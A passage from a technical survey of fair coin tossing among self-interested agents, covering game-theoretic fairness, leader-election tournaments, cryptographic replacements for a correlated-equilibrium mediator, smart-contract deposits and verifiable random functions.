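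A smaller bias requires more rounds of messages. Miller proved in 2020 that the number of rounds must grow exponentially in $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the bias. For a bias of $10^{-8}$, a weak coin takes at least $10^{19}$ rounds. Arora and colleagues show that a small penalty for cheaters who get caught reduces this number. If the winner gets 1 point and a cheater who is caught loses 0.01, one of their protocols achieves the same bias in $10^{16}$ rounds with 24 quantum bits. With a penalty of 1 point, another takes 25,180 rounds and has a bias of 0.09. They think this second protocol might be feasible to test in an experiment.

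Quitting is still a problem when protocols use quantum messages instead of assumptions about computing power. In Ambainis's protocol, Bob stops without a result if he catches Alice cheating. The coin toss in *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions* (2026) also aborts if Bob rejects Alice's opening. If Bob had to produce a bit anyway, Alice could bias it by refusing to open whenever she had lost, as in Blum's protocol.

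### What the theorem leaves open

Cleve's theorem depends on several assumptions, and agents can escape it by giving one of them up.

| Assumption | How agents can give it up |
|---|---|
| An honest party must output a bit even after an abort | Count an abort as a loss, or stop the draw and take the quitter's deposit |
| Every bias counts, whoever it helps | Allow biases that no cheater can profit from, which is game-theoretic fairness |
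| Half or more of the participants may cheat | Admit only participants of whom most are honest |
| A party can work out its backup bit before its next message is due | Make the result so slow to compute that the deadline passes first |
| The random bits come from the participants | Use a public beacon or a trusted mediator |
| Messages travel one at a time | Have everyone send at once, so that nobody moves last |

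The problem would be trivial if all parties could send their messages simultaneously, as Haitner and Tsfadia remark. But on a real network, someone or something has to hold each message until all of them have arrived.

Agents can also keep all the assumptions and accept a small bias. If a coin flip decides who gets a machine worth 1 unit a night, a cheater in the hidden-round protocol gains at most about 0.0025 units a night with 100 rounds of messages, and at most about 0.00025 with 1,000 rounds.

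## Is it enough that nobody gains by cheating?

In Cleve's theorem, any bias counts as a failure of the protocol, even one that only hurts the cheater. But if the worst Alice can do is make Bob more likely to win the car, Bob won't complain and Alice has no reason to cheat. Game-theoretic fairness permits this kind of bias because it requires only that no cheater can profit by biasing the outcome, whereas strong fairness forbids a noticeable bias in any direction.

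Blum's telephone flip meets the weaker requirement, that nobody gains by cheating, if an abort counts as a loss. As long as nobody breaks the commitment, Alice and Bob can then bias the coin only against themselves, so neither can win more than half the time by cheating.

When two agents want opposite results, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so a rule that protects the honest agent also keeps the other from gaining by cheating. In larger groups, protecting honest agents and preventing gains from cheating are different requirements.

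### Three kinds of fairness for groups

Chung and colleagues study a game in which each agent publicly backs 0 or 1. It gets a payoff of 1 if the coin lands on its side and 0 otherwise, so when everyone is honest, each agent expects ½. They define three kinds of fairness:

- Maximin fairness: no honest agent expects noticeably less than ½, even if all the others collude against it.
- Cooperative-strategy-proof (CSP) fairness: no coalition of up to all but one of the agents can noticeably raise its members' total payoff.
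- Strong-Nash fairness: no coalition can noticeably raise the payoff of every one of its members.

Suppose agent A wants the coin to land on 0, while B and C want 1. If A and B could force a 0, their total payoff would be 1, the same as if the coin landed on 1. They gain nothing together, so CSP fairness allows this. But C's expected payoff drops from ½ to 0, so maximin fairness rules it out.

Strong-Nash fairness is the easiest to achieve. If a coalition includes both agents who want 0 and agents who want 1, it can't make all its members better off, because raising the chance of one result lowers the chance of the other. A protocol therefore only has to stop coalitions whose members all want the same result. Chung and colleagues do this with a duel, in which one agent who wants 0 and one who wants 1 play Blum's flip, and the whole group accepts the result. A coalition whose members all want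 the same result contains at most one of the duellists, and Blum's flip prevents that duellist from gaining by cheating.

Side payments can defeat the duel. Suppose A and D want 0, while B, C and E want 1, and A duels with B. C and E can pay A to lose on purpose. The coin then always lands on 1, so A, C and E get a total of 2 instead of the 1.5 they would expect from an honest flip. If C and E each pay A 0.3, A gets 0.6 and they keep 0.7 each, which is more than the ½ each would expect from an honest flip. CSP fairness rules out such deals. The duel is adequate if agents can't make binding contracts, because Chung and colleagues prove that strong-Nash fairness then stops every coalition that would hold together without one.

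### A protocol for a single dissenter

CSP fairness is possible when all the agents but one want the same result. Let A again be the only agent who wants 0. Chung and colleagues' protocol works like this for three agents:

1. A, B and C each commit to a random bit.
2. A opens its commitment.
3. B and C open theirs.
4. If B or C failed to open, the result is 0. Otherwise it is the XOR of all the opened bits, leaving out A's bit if A failed to open.

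Suppose the bits are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C, so that an honest run gives 1.

| Who refuses to open | Result | Why it doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 XOR 0 = 0 | A is lucky here, but it had to decide before seeing the other bits, so its chance is still ½ |
| B or C, acting alone | 0 | The quitter wanted 1 |
| B or C, by agreement between them | 0 | Both wanted 1 |
| B, by agreement with A | 0 | A gains 1 and B loses 1 |

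B and C may know the result before they open, but they can use this knowledge only to turn a 1 into a 0. The order matters because if A opened last, it could control the coin by committing to 1 and then choosing whether to open its commitment.

The last row of the table shows why this protocol isn't maximin fair. A and B can always force a 0 without reducing their total, which leaves C with nothing.

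For the same group, Chung and colleagues give a maximin-fair protocol that works if cheaters can only quit. A tosses a coin and announces the result, and if A stays silent, the result is 1. This protocol fails if A can lie about its coin, and they prove that no protocol for this group is maximin fair against cheaters who can lie. If one existed, the chance of a 1 could not fall noticeably below ½ whatever random bits A fed into it, because that would harm B and C. Since this chance averages ½ over all of A's possible bits, almost none of them could raise it noticeably either.

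Suppose A tells B its bits but otherwise behaves honestly. With A's bits fixed, B and C are in effect tossing a two-party coin. By Cleve's theorem, one of them, say B, can then bias the coin by choosing whether to quit in a certain round or the next. The bias has to be towards 1, because a bias towards 0 would harm C. But B could also reverse the plan, quitting in the later round whenever the original plan would have it quit in the earlier one, and vice versa. Together, the two plans cover the same cases as always quitting in the earlier round and always quitting in the later one. Always quitting in either round must give a 1 half the time, since B could do that without A's help and a bias would harm A or C. The two plans' chances of a 1 therefore add up to 1, so if one plan gives more than ½, the reverse gives less and harms C.

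### At least two agents on each side

If A has an ally D who also wants 0, the single-dissenter protocol fails. A and D can pay B to quit, which makes the result 0 every time. The three then get 2 in total instead of 1.5. If the rule made the result 1 whenever B quit, B would quit for its own benefit.

Chung and colleagues prove that when at least two agents want 0 and at least two want 1, no protocol can be maximin fair or CSP fair against coalitions of all but one agent, even if cheaters can only quit. For maximin fairness, the proof divides the agents into two camps, each with at least one agent who wants 0 and one who wants 1. If one camp colludes, any bias would harm an honest agent in the other. A maximin fair protocol would therefore be a strongly fair coin toss between two parties, which Cleve's theorem rules out. When equally many agents want each result, a coalition's gain equals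 the honest agents' loss, so the same argument rules out CSP fairness. When the numbers are unequal, the proof is longer and similar to the one about A's random bits.

| Three or more agents, all but one of whom may collude | One agent against the rest | At least two on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin fairness | Possible only if cheaters do nothing worse than quit | Impossible |
| CSP fairness | Possible | Impossible |
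| Strong-Nash fairness | Possible | Possible |

### How large a coalition can be

Few groups need protection against a coalition of everyone else. Wu, Asharov and Shi (2022) found exactly how large a coalition a CSP-fair protocol can withstand. Branco, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences*, build a protocol that reaches the same limit. If $n_0$ of the $n$ agents are on the smaller side, the largest coalition is

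$$t = \begin{cases} n - \left\lfloor \tfrac32 n_0 \right\rfloor & \text{if } n \ge \tfrac72 n_0, \\[4pt] \left\lfloor \tfrac23 n - \tfrac56 n_0 \right\rfloor + \left\lceil \tfrac12 n_0 \right\rceil & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down and $\lceil\ \rceil$ rounding up. For ten agents, this gives:

| Agents on the smaller side | Largest coalition withstood |
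|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 |

A strongly fair coin for ten agents withstands only four cheaters. Game-theoretic fairness therefore lets the coin withstand many more cheaters when the group nearly agrees, but only one more when the group is evenly split.

In Branco and colleagues' design, the agents who want 0 jointly toss one coin by secret sharing, and those who want 1 toss another. The result is the XOR of the two coins. The agents open the smaller side's coin first. Suppose two agents want 0 and eight want 1. Suppose also that opening the smaller side's coin takes both of its agents' shares, and opening the larger side's coin takes seven of eight. If the agents can't open the smaller side's coin, it counts as 0. If they can't open the larger side's coin, the result is 0.

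A coalition of seven can't profit from this. Controlling the larger side's coin takes seven agents who want 1, which leaves no room for anyone from the smaller side, so the other coin stays random. Blocking the larger side's coin takes only two agents who want 1. But blocking produces a 0, which only two agents in the whole group want, so at least as many coalition members lose as gain.

With an eighth member, a coalition that wants 1 can always get it. Seven members are on the larger side, where they can read the one other agent's number from their shares, then choose their own numbers to make that side's coin a 1. The eighth member, on the smaller side, waits for its partner's share and withholds its own if the smaller side's coin is also a 1.

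### Richer preferences and stronger cheaters

Agents choosing among several outcomes may like some more than others. For example, one agent might value three time slots at 6, 3 and 0, while another values them at 4, 4 and 1. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) shows that CSP fairness against majority coalitions is still possible. It reduces the problem to "split-bet" preferences, where every agent's values add up to the same total, as these two agents' values do (9). If a third agent's values added up to only 6, adding 1 to each would raise the total to 9 without changing what the agent could gain by cheating.

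Zhang and Wu give one protocol that withstands coalitions containing most of the agents and another that withstands coalitions holding most of the total utility. They also prove an impossibility result for split bets on a two-sided coin, which shows that their protocols are nearly the best possible.

These protocols rely on commitments or encryption that a cheater lacks the computing power to break. *Game Theory Does Not Always Help* (Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues, 2026) considers statistical security, which must hold even against cheaters with unlimited computing power. The paper proves that if half or more of the agents may cheat, no statistically secure protocol is game-theoretically fair, except in a group of four where one agent wants a different outcome from the other three. Strong fairness was already achievable when fewer than half may cheat, so under statistical security agents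 gain almost nothing by settling for game-theoretic fairness.

Liu-Zhang and colleagues also consider agents who can send each other direct messages but have no broadcast channel. If a third or more of these agents may cheat, no game-theoretically fair protocol with a practical number of rounds exists, even against cheaters with ordinary computers, except for a group of six with a single dissenter. Nine agents who communicate only in pairs therefore can't protect themselves against a coalition of three, whereas with broadcast they could withstand at least four cheaters, however their preferences are split.

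### Choosing a leader by tournament

Agents choosing which one of them gets a prize can use a much simpler protocol. Chung, Chan and colleagues describe a well-known tournament of two-party flips in *Game-Theoretically Fair Leader Election in O(log log n) Rounds under Majority Coalitions*. Suppose eight agents want the same machine. They form four pairs, and each pair plays Blum's flip. The four winners pair up and flip again, and the last two play a final. An agent that fails to commit or to open its commitment loses, and its opponent advances. If both fail, the one whose name comes first alphabetically advances.

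An honest agent wins each flip with probability at least ½, whatever its opponent does, so it wins the machine with probability at least 1/8, even if the other seven agents collude. This also limits a coalition to its share. If six agents collude, the two honest ones each keep at least a 1/8 chance, which leaves the coalition at most 6/8. The tournament is therefore both maximin fair and CSP fair against coalitions of any size, and it requires no deposits. However, each identity gets a share, so an operator who enters six copies gets six shares.

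This is consistent with the impossibility results for a two-sided coin, where helping an agent on one side always harms those on the other. In the tournament, an agent that quits gives up its chance of winning without reducing any honest agent's chance below 1/8.

The number of successive flips grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so 1,024 agents need ten. Agents can save time by accepting approximate fairness. Komargodski, Matsuo and colleagues (2022), in *log∗-Round Game-Theoretically-Fair Leader Election*, call a protocol $(1-\varepsilon)$-fair if no coalition can raise its chance above $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ times its fair share, and no honest agent's chance falls below $1-\varepsilon$ times its fair share. In their protocols, $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, whereas the bias of a strongly fair coin can shrink no faster than one over the number of rounds.

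When a protocol is only approximately fair, stopping a coalition from gaining no longer protects individuals. If 99 out of 100 agents collude to exclude the last one, their combined chance of winning rises only from 99% to 100%, but the victim's falls from 1% to zero. Komargodski and colleagues show that this can happen in a simple protocol for choosing a committee. Each agent commits to one of several bins, everyone reveals their choice, and the agents in the bin with the fewest members form the committee. A large coalition can spread its members evenly, see which bin the victim chose, and have its members in the other bins refuse to reveal their choices. Those bins then have fewer members than the victim's, so the victim is left off the committee. The full protocol adds a system of virtual identities, and they prove that it protects individuals as well.

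Chung, Chan and colleagues point out another problem with averages. Suppose Alice and Bob play Blum's flip, but one time in a hundred Bob's program sends Alice its secret coins at the start. Alice's average gain from cheating is tiny, but she can guarantee a win whenever she receives the coins. They therefore propose "sequential" fairness, which requires that, except with negligible probability, no coalition ever reaches a point where it has a noticeable reason to cheat. The hidden-round protocol from the previous section would fail this test, because an agent sometimes learns that it would gain by quitting immediately.

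### Agents with hidden or changing aims

Most of these protocols use the agents' declared preferences to decide who opens first and what happens after an abort, so an agent can gain a lot by declaring a false preference. In the single-dissenter protocol, if B claims to want 1 but really wants 0, it can refuse to open, and the penalty for quitting then gives it 0 every time instead of half the time.

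Chung and colleagues prove that if agents can lie about their private preferences, no protocol for three or more agents achieves even strong-Nash fairness for every possible set of preferences. Such a protocol is possible if cheaters must declare their true preferences, even if they can still quit and choose their random bits.

Branco and colleagues give an example of a coalition that profits by lying about its preferences. Three of five agents collude. Two of them want the coin to come up 0 and one wants 1, but they declare that one wants 0 and two want 1. Cleve's theorem implies that a coalition of this size can bias the coin in some direction. A protocol that is fair for the declared preferences must prevent the coalition from biasing the coin towards 1, so the bias must be towards 0, which is what most of the coalition really wants.

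The proposed remedy is an authority that signs each agent's preference before the toss and publishes only how many agents want each result. Agents then take part under random identifiers and send their messages through an anonymous broadcast channel, so nobody can link an agent to its preference. If a coalition cheats, the honest agents still get a result, one that the coalition doesn't prefer. The authority takes no part in the tosses, so the agents can make as many as they like after registering once.

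An agent can still lie when it registers. Branco and colleagues argue that a regulator or membership registry could often check what agents say, and that agents have to register before they learn the others' preferences. But signing doesn't stop an agent's interests from changing later. Suppose B truthfully registers that it wants 1, then makes a private bet that pays 1.5 if the coin lands on 0. B now prefers 0 and can force it by quitting. An outsider could also get B to quit by offering it slightly more than 1, since B can't earn more than 1 by opening.

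Even without payment, a slight wish to harm C would give A and B reason enough to force a 0 in the same protocol, since doing so doesn't reduce their total payoff. CSP fairness assumes that coalitions care only about their own payoffs, while maximin fairness assumes nothing about what the others want. Maximin fairness is therefore the safer guarantee for an agent with hostile or unpredictable rivals.

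The tournament gives each honest agent this protection, because its chance of winning each flip is at least ½ even against an opponent who wants to hurt it. But a bribe can change the agents' odds. If somebody who has bet on an honest agent pays its first opponent to quit, that agent's chance of winning the machine doubles from 1/8 to 1/4. The agents who took no bribe are no worse off than in an honest tournament, but anyone who bet against that agent at the original odds has been cheated.

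## Can agents get private, correlated advice without a mediator?

In most of the draws described so far, all the participants see the result. In Chicken, such a draw is worth at most 3 each on average, compared with 3⅓ for a mediator's private advice. A coin flip can't replace the mediator because both agents compute the result and so know each other's action. One agent can't make the draw and send the other its half either, because the first agent would see both.

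Dodis and colleagues call the task correlated element selection. Two players know a list of pairs of actions, one for each player, and have to pick one pair at random. Each player must learn only its own action and whatever it can infer from that about the other's. Tossing a common coin is the special case in which the two actions in each pair are the same, so there is nothing to hide.

### Drawing from an encrypted list

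The protocol encrypts the list with a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages but not decrypt them. The encryption must be blindable, meaning that anyone can turn an encryption of an unknown message $m$ into a fresh random encryption of $m + m'$ for a chosen $m'$. Adding zero produces a new encryption of the same message.

The ElGamal scheme lets anyone change how an encrypted message looks without changing the message. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 23, the secret key is 3 and the public key is $2^3 = 8$. To encrypt the message 4, a sender picks a random $r$ and computes $(2^r,\, 4\cdot 8^r)$, which is (4, 3) for $r = 2$. Anyone can then pick a random $s$ and multiply the first part by $2^s$ and the second by $8^s$, which gives (13, 2) for $s = 5$. The holder of the secret key divides the second part by the cube of the first and gets 4 in both cases. With keys of realistic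 length, nobody else can feasibly tell that the two encryptions contain the same message.

The players also use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one player prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a player can prove that an encrypted list contains the agreed pairs without revealing their order.

In Chicken, the list is (C, C), (C, D), (D, C). Dodis and colleagues call the two players the Preparer and the Chooser.

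1. The Preparer shuffles the three pairs, encrypts all six actions and sends them to the Chooser. It proves in zero knowledge that it did this correctly.
2. The Chooser picks a position at random, blinds the encrypted first action at that position with zero, and sends it back. It proves that this action came from the list, without revealing the position.
3. The Preparer decrypts the action and learns its own advice. It then sends the Chooser all the second actions in their shuffled order, along with the random numbers it used to encrypt them.
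4. The Chooser reads the action at its position. It encrypts this action again with the same random number and checks that the result matches what it received in step 1.

Suppose the shuffled order is (C, D), (D, C), (C, C) and the Chooser picks the third position. The Preparer decrypts a C, which could have come from the first or third position, so as far as it knows, the Chooser's advice is equally likely to be D or C. The Chooser sees the second actions D, C, C and learns that its own advice is C. Since the second position also has a C, it can't tell whether the Preparer's advice is D or C.

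If the Chooser didn't blind the encrypted action, the Preparer would recognise it and know the whole pair. The Preparer could also learn the pair by encrypting a different label at each position instead of its actions, so it has to prove that the list is correct. If the Chooser didn't have to give a proof too, it could ignore the list, encrypt a C with the public key and send that. The Preparer would then yield every time, and the Chooser could always dare.

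The exchange takes five messages and about $\tfrac32 nk$ blinding operations, where $n$ is the length of the list and $k$ is the security parameter. Chicken with $k = 40$ takes about 180 operations. If the pairs have unequal probabilities, the players repeat the more likely ones in the list, so a pair with a probability of one in a million requires a list of a million entries.

*Efficient Correlated Action Selection* (Atallah, Blanton and colleagues, 2007) avoids the long list. The players shuffle the encrypted pairs together with their probabilities, written as whole numbers, and compute running totals of the probabilities. They then jointly draw a random number and find the pair whose interval contains it. The position of that pair reveals nothing, because neither player knows the shuffled order. The amount of work grows with the number of pairs times the number of bits in the probabilities,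 instead of doubling with each extra bit.

### When one player learns its advice first

The Preparer learns its advice in step 3, before the Chooser learns anything, and can then abort. If the players draw again after an abort, a Preparer advised to play C will abort, because it expects 2.5 from continuing and 3⅓ from a new draw.

| Reruns allowed | Preparer's expected payoff | Chooser's expected payoff |
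|---|---|---|
| None, and nobody quits | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| One | 3.89 | 2.56 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 1 |

With one rerun, the Preparer keeps a D, which it gets a third of the time, and otherwise draws again. Its expected payoff is therefore ⅓·5 + ⅔·3⅓ ≈ 3.89. With unlimited reruns, it quits each run until it gets D.

The Preparer can leave the protocol, but it still has to play Chicken, so Dodis and colleagues have the Chooser punish it there. If either player stops or is caught cheating, the other holds it to its minimax payoff, which is 1 in Chicken. The Chooser does this by daring, since the Preparer's best response is then to yield. With this threat, a Preparer that hears C does better to continue, because it expects 2.5 from continuing and at most 1 from quitting.

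This threat is always strong enough in a correlated equilibrium. Given the advice a player receives, following it is a best response to what the other player may have been advised to do, so it earns at least as much as a best response to the most hostile behaviour possible. Dodis and colleagues conclude that two players can achieve the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by talking before the game, if secure two-party computation is possible. The result is a computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player with realistic computing power can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating.

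They also show that any stable outcome of the talk and the game together is a correlated equilibrium of the original game, so no protocol can make the players always choose (C, C) and get 4 each.

The threat is believable in Chicken because daring against a player who yields gives a payoff of 5, the highest in the game. But this also gives the Chooser a reason to claim an abort that never happened. Suppose it hears C, which is worth 2.5, and announces that the Preparer's last message didn't arrive. If the Preparer expects punishment, it will yield, and the Chooser will get 5. The theorem assumes that both players know who deviated. On an unreliable network, they would need a message record that both accept.

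In other games, punishment also hurts the punisher. Consider this one, in which either player can stay out:

| | Left | Middle | Right | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 5 | 5, 4 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| **Centre** | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Out** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players stay out and get 4 each. A mediator can do better by picking, with equal probability, one of the six cells in which nobody stays out and nobody gets 0. This is a correlated equilibrium that gives the row player about 4.17 and the column player 4.5.

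A row player that hears "top" expects only 3.5, so it would like to quit and have both players stay out. The column player can threaten to limit the row player to 3 by choosing a suitable random mix of left, middle and right. The row player's best response is then to stay out, which gives both players 3, but the column player would get 4 by staying out too. The threat therefore works only if the row player believes the column player would give up a point to carry it out.

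Dodis and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which game theorists call an empty threat. They regard it as a weakness of Nash equilibrium, which requires a player's strategy to be optimal only if the other player follows its own equilibrium strategy.

### Threats that a player would carry out

Subgame perfection, the textbook way to rule out empty threats, requires players to act optimally after every possible sequence of messages. In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010) explain why this is too strict for cryptography. For any particular commitment, some small program has the hidden value built in and can simply output it. No practical program can do this for every commitment, so none is optimal after every message.

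They require only that no player face an empty threat. A player faces one if it could gain by deviating, given that the other player would then act in that other player's own interest. Their protocol numbers a list of Nash equilibria and draws a number by running several of Blum's coin flips in parallel. The players then play the equilibrium with that number. If one player aborts, both instead play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the player who aborted. The other player goes along with this because it can't gain by switching to another action in a Nash equilibrium.

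The protocol covers lotteries over Nash equilibria, provided no other lottery over the same equilibria would give both players more. In Chicken, that includes the fair coin toss between (D, C) and (C, D), which gives each player 3, but not the private advice that gives each 3⅓. Gradwohl and colleagues therefore make the threats credible in cases where a public signal would be enough.

Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen extend the method to private advice in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*. They find that players don't need empty threats if every piece of advice is worth at least as much to its recipient as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. Chicken passes this test because the worst advice is worth 2.5 and the worst Nash equilibrium is worth 1. The game with the option to stay out fails it because "top" is worth 3.5 and the only Nash equilibrium is worth 4. They also prove that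 if every draw that gives certain payoffs fails this test, no protocol can achieve those payoffs without empty threats.

Letting the other player learn its advice first doesn't help. If the row player learns last and hears "top", then just before the game it can publish everything it has seen. The other player then knows the row player's advice, so the private signal has become public and only a Nash equilibrium is stable. In this game, that means both stay out and the row player gets 4. Releasing the advice gradually also fails, because the row player can wait until it knows all of its advice and then publish it.

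Private advice also requires stronger cryptography than a public lottery. Gradwohl and colleagues show that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, are enough for lotteries over Nash equilibria. Hubáček and colleagues prove that some of these lotteries require one-way functions. They also show that a protocol that gives both players the best payoff in a certain version of Chicken could be used to build oblivious transfer, in which the sender can't tell which message the receiver learned. In the game, a player that hears D knows that the other heard C, but a player that hears C can't tell whether the other knows its advice.

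### Deposits in place of threats

If the players put down deposits, they can punish a cheater without doing anything in the game itself. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* gives two protocols in which a smart contract holds the deposits and settles disputes. The simpler one uses oblivious transfer, and would work like this for Chicken:

1. Alice gets a secret random number from a separate contract, along with a proof that she can later use to show that she didn't change it. The number determines her action.
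2. She lists the actions that Bob may receive, given hers. If she has D, Bob must get C. If she has C, he gets C or D with equal probability. A shorter list would reveal her action, so she uses (C, C) in the first case and (C, D) in the second. She shuffles the list and publishes commitments to it and to her random number.
3. Bob creates two public keys whose product is a fixed number, chosen so that he can know the secret key for only one of them. Alice encrypts one entry with each key. Bob can decrypt only the entry he chose, and Alice doesn't know which one that is.
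4. They play the game and then reveal their secrets. If Alice cheated, Bob can prove it to the contract and claim her deposit.

Alice can still cheat Bob during the game. If she has C, she can send the list (C, C) anyway and then dare, which earns her 5 instead of an expected 2.5. Bob finds out only afterwards, so her deposit must be worth more than 2.5. The other protocol prevents this with a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check. Before the game, Alice proves that she used the right list and shuffled and encrypted it correctly. Bob doesn't act until he has checked the proof.

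To save money, Alice is supposed to send Bob the encrypted list outside the blockchain, but she might not send it, or Bob might falsely claim that she didn't. If Bob complains, the contract requires Alice to publish the list on the blockchain, and each of them pays half the fee. Alice therefore has no reason to withhold the list if she intends to continue, and Bob has no reason to complain if he has received it. If the list is too long to publish, Bob can demand a single random entry instead.

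Alice can still quit after she learns her action. If the players restart with new deposits after a complete stop, she gains 3⅓ − 2½ = ⅚ by quitting whenever her action is C. The penalty for quitting must therefore be at least ⅚.

When both players are honest, either protocol takes six blockchain transactions. The fees total about $4.30 by the paper's calculation, with ether, Ethereum's currency, at $3,100. If Alice cheats, resolving the dispute in the simpler protocol adds at least 1.7 cents per list entry, while the zk-SNARK protocol costs about $14 in total. The zk-SNARK protocol is therefore cheaper in a dispute only if the list has at least 578 entries, and the list for Chicken has two.

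Agents who can use deposits may not need private advice. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo have a smart contract openly announce the action each player should take. After the game, each player tells the contract whether the other complied, and the contract destroys the deposit of any player reported for not complying. In Chicken, the contract could always announce (C, C), telling both players to yield. By their formula, each player would deposit 2, so a player who dares would get 5 but lose 2. Both players therefore do better to yield and get 4 each, which is more than any private advice could give them.

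The contract can't observe the game, so it has to rely on the players' reports. Because it destroys the deposits instead of handing them over, a player gains nothing from a false report, but also nothing from a true one. The scheme therefore depends on players telling the truth when they have no incentive to.

A player could also threaten to make a false report unless the other pays. Hubáček and Yeo conclude that their protocol is safe from such extortion if every announced pair gives the two players equal payoffs, as (C, C) does. Their analysis assumes that the players have known identities, have access to courts and start with no money beyond their deposits.

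### Quantum messages and a right to reject

The two-player protocols discussed so far are secure only if cheaters have limited computing power. *A quantum protocol for sampling correlated equilibria unconditionally and without a mediator* (Kerenidis and Zhang, 2011) removes this assumption by using quantum weak coin flips, whose bias can be made as small as the players like. The players number the pairs of actions in binary and choose the number one bit at a time. For each bit, both announce which value they prefer. If they agree, they use that value; otherwise they flip a coin.

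Suppose the players approximate Chicken's three equally likely pairs with a list of four: (C, C), (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C). The first bit decides between the first two pairs, which give each player 4, and the last two, which give each player 3 on average. Both prefer the first two, so they end up with (C, C) without flipping a coin.

Both players now know the whole pair, so each would like to dare. Kerenidis and Zhang add a final stage in which each player can accept or reject what the other did, and both get 0 if either rejects. This is enough for an approximate Nash equilibrium, but in Chicken that equilibrium depends on a threat that isn't credible, because a player that yielded when the other dared gets 1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting.

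The final stage also requires someone to cancel the players' payoffs when one of them rejects. Some games have a referee who can do this. Without one, the protocol is still useful for lotteries over Nash equilibria, where neither player wants to deviate after seeing the result. The quantum messages therefore provide a coin flip that is secure against unlimited computing power, but not private advice.

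### Three or more agents

Larger groups can replace a mediator with secret sharing, which also lets them toss a common coin when most participants are honest. In *Cryptography and Game Theory*, Dodis and Rabin describe joint computations that can give each participant a different output. To give private advice, the participants compute shares of each agent's recommended action and send those shares only to that agent. A coalition with too few shares can't read anyone else's advice, and if enough agents are honest, it can't block the advice either.

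| What the group has | Cheaters it can withstand |
|---|---|
| Private channels between each pair | Fewer than a third, even with unlimited computing power |
| Private channels and a broadcast channel | Fewer than half, even with unlimited computing power, with a tiny chance of error |
| The same channels, and cheaters with limited computing power | Any number short of the whole group, but the cheaters may take their advice and stop |

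Game theorists reached similar thresholds by asking when players could replace a mediator just by talking. Forges (1990) and Bárány (1992) proved that four players can reproduce any Nash equilibrium of a game with a mediator if only one player may deviate. Bárány also gave a three-player example in which this is impossible unless the others can punish a deviator. Ben-Porath (2003) showed that three players are enough if the game has a Nash equilibrium that is worse for all of them than following the mediator's advice, because they can punish a deviation by switching to that equilibrium.

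*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) points out that the four-player result relies on a threat that isn't credible. If there are five players and one may deviate, the players can also reproduce a sequential equilibrium by talking to each other. In a sequential equilibrium, every player acts in its own interest at each point in the conversation.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006) extended these results to coalitions. To withstand a coalition of $k$ players without punishment, a group needs more than $3k$ members. If the players know each other's payoffs and can punish a deviating coalition, it needs only more than $2k$. An operator with two copies of its agent counts as a coalition of two, so the group needs seven agents without punishment and five with it.

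## What do verifiable random functions prevent, and what do they leave open?

Agents that draw lots every few minutes can save work by using a verifiable random function (VRF) to commit once instead of before every draw. A VRF uses a secret key to produce an output that looks random to anyone without the key, along with a proof that the output is correct. When an agent publishes the matching public key, it fixes its contribution to every future draw, but it can still refuse to publish a contribution.

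### A signature with only one valid value

Micali, Rabin and Vadhan introduced VRFs in 1999. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *RFC 9381*, specify versions that programmers can implement. (The document is informational and is not an official internet standard.) Apart from key generation, a VRF consists of three algorithms:

- **Prove** takes the secret key and an input, and produces a proof.
- **Proof to hash** turns the proof into the output.
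- **Verify** takes the public key, the input and the proof. It returns the output if the proof is valid, and "invalid" otherwise.

These algorithms should have three properties. Provability means the verifier accepts every honestly made proof. Uniqueness means nobody can find valid proofs of two different outputs for the same key and input. Pseudorandomness means anyone without the secret key can't tell an output from a random value until they see its proof, even if they have seen outputs and proofs for other inputs.

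One version in *RFC 9381* uses RSA signatures. As a toy example, suppose the public key is (33, 3), the secret key is 7, and the input hashes to 5. The owner divides $5^7$ by 33 and gets the remainder 14. This is the proof, and its hash is the output. Anyone can check that $14^3$ leaves remainder 5 when divided by 33. No other number below 33 passes the check, because the cubes of these numbers all leave different remainders. With keys of realistic length, only the owner can find the number that works.

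An owner can break uniqueness by deliberately creating a bad key. If the public key contained 21 instead of 33, the cubes of 2, 8 and 11 would all leave remainder 8 when divided by 21, so the owner could choose among three valid proofs for an input that hashes to 8. Goldberg and colleagues therefore rule out using the RSA version when participants might generate keys dishonestly. Their other version, based on elliptic curves, guarantees uniqueness for every key.

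### One draw with registered keys

Suppose four agents want the same machine tonight.

1. Each agent generates a pair of keys and registers the public one.
2. After registration closes, the agents take as their input a public random value that nobody could have predicted.
3. Each agent computes its output on that input and publishes it with the proof.
4. The agents check the proofs, and the one with the lowest output gets the machine.

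If the outputs, written as fractions of the largest possible value, are 0.61, 0.18, 0.83 and 0.44, the second agent wins because it has the lowest output. The agents can reuse their keys the next night and need only a new input. An agent that doesn't publish its output loses, so withholding can't reduce an honest agent's chance below ¼.

The agents could also pick the winner directly from the public random value, but VRFs reduce a cheater's advantage if it can influence that value. A cheater who could try ten values and keep the best would win a direct draw with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. With VRFs, it can't compute its rivals' outputs, so its best option is to keep the value that gives it the lowest output. It then wins with probability 10/13, or about 77%. That is still a large advantage, so the agents also need an input that is hard to influence.

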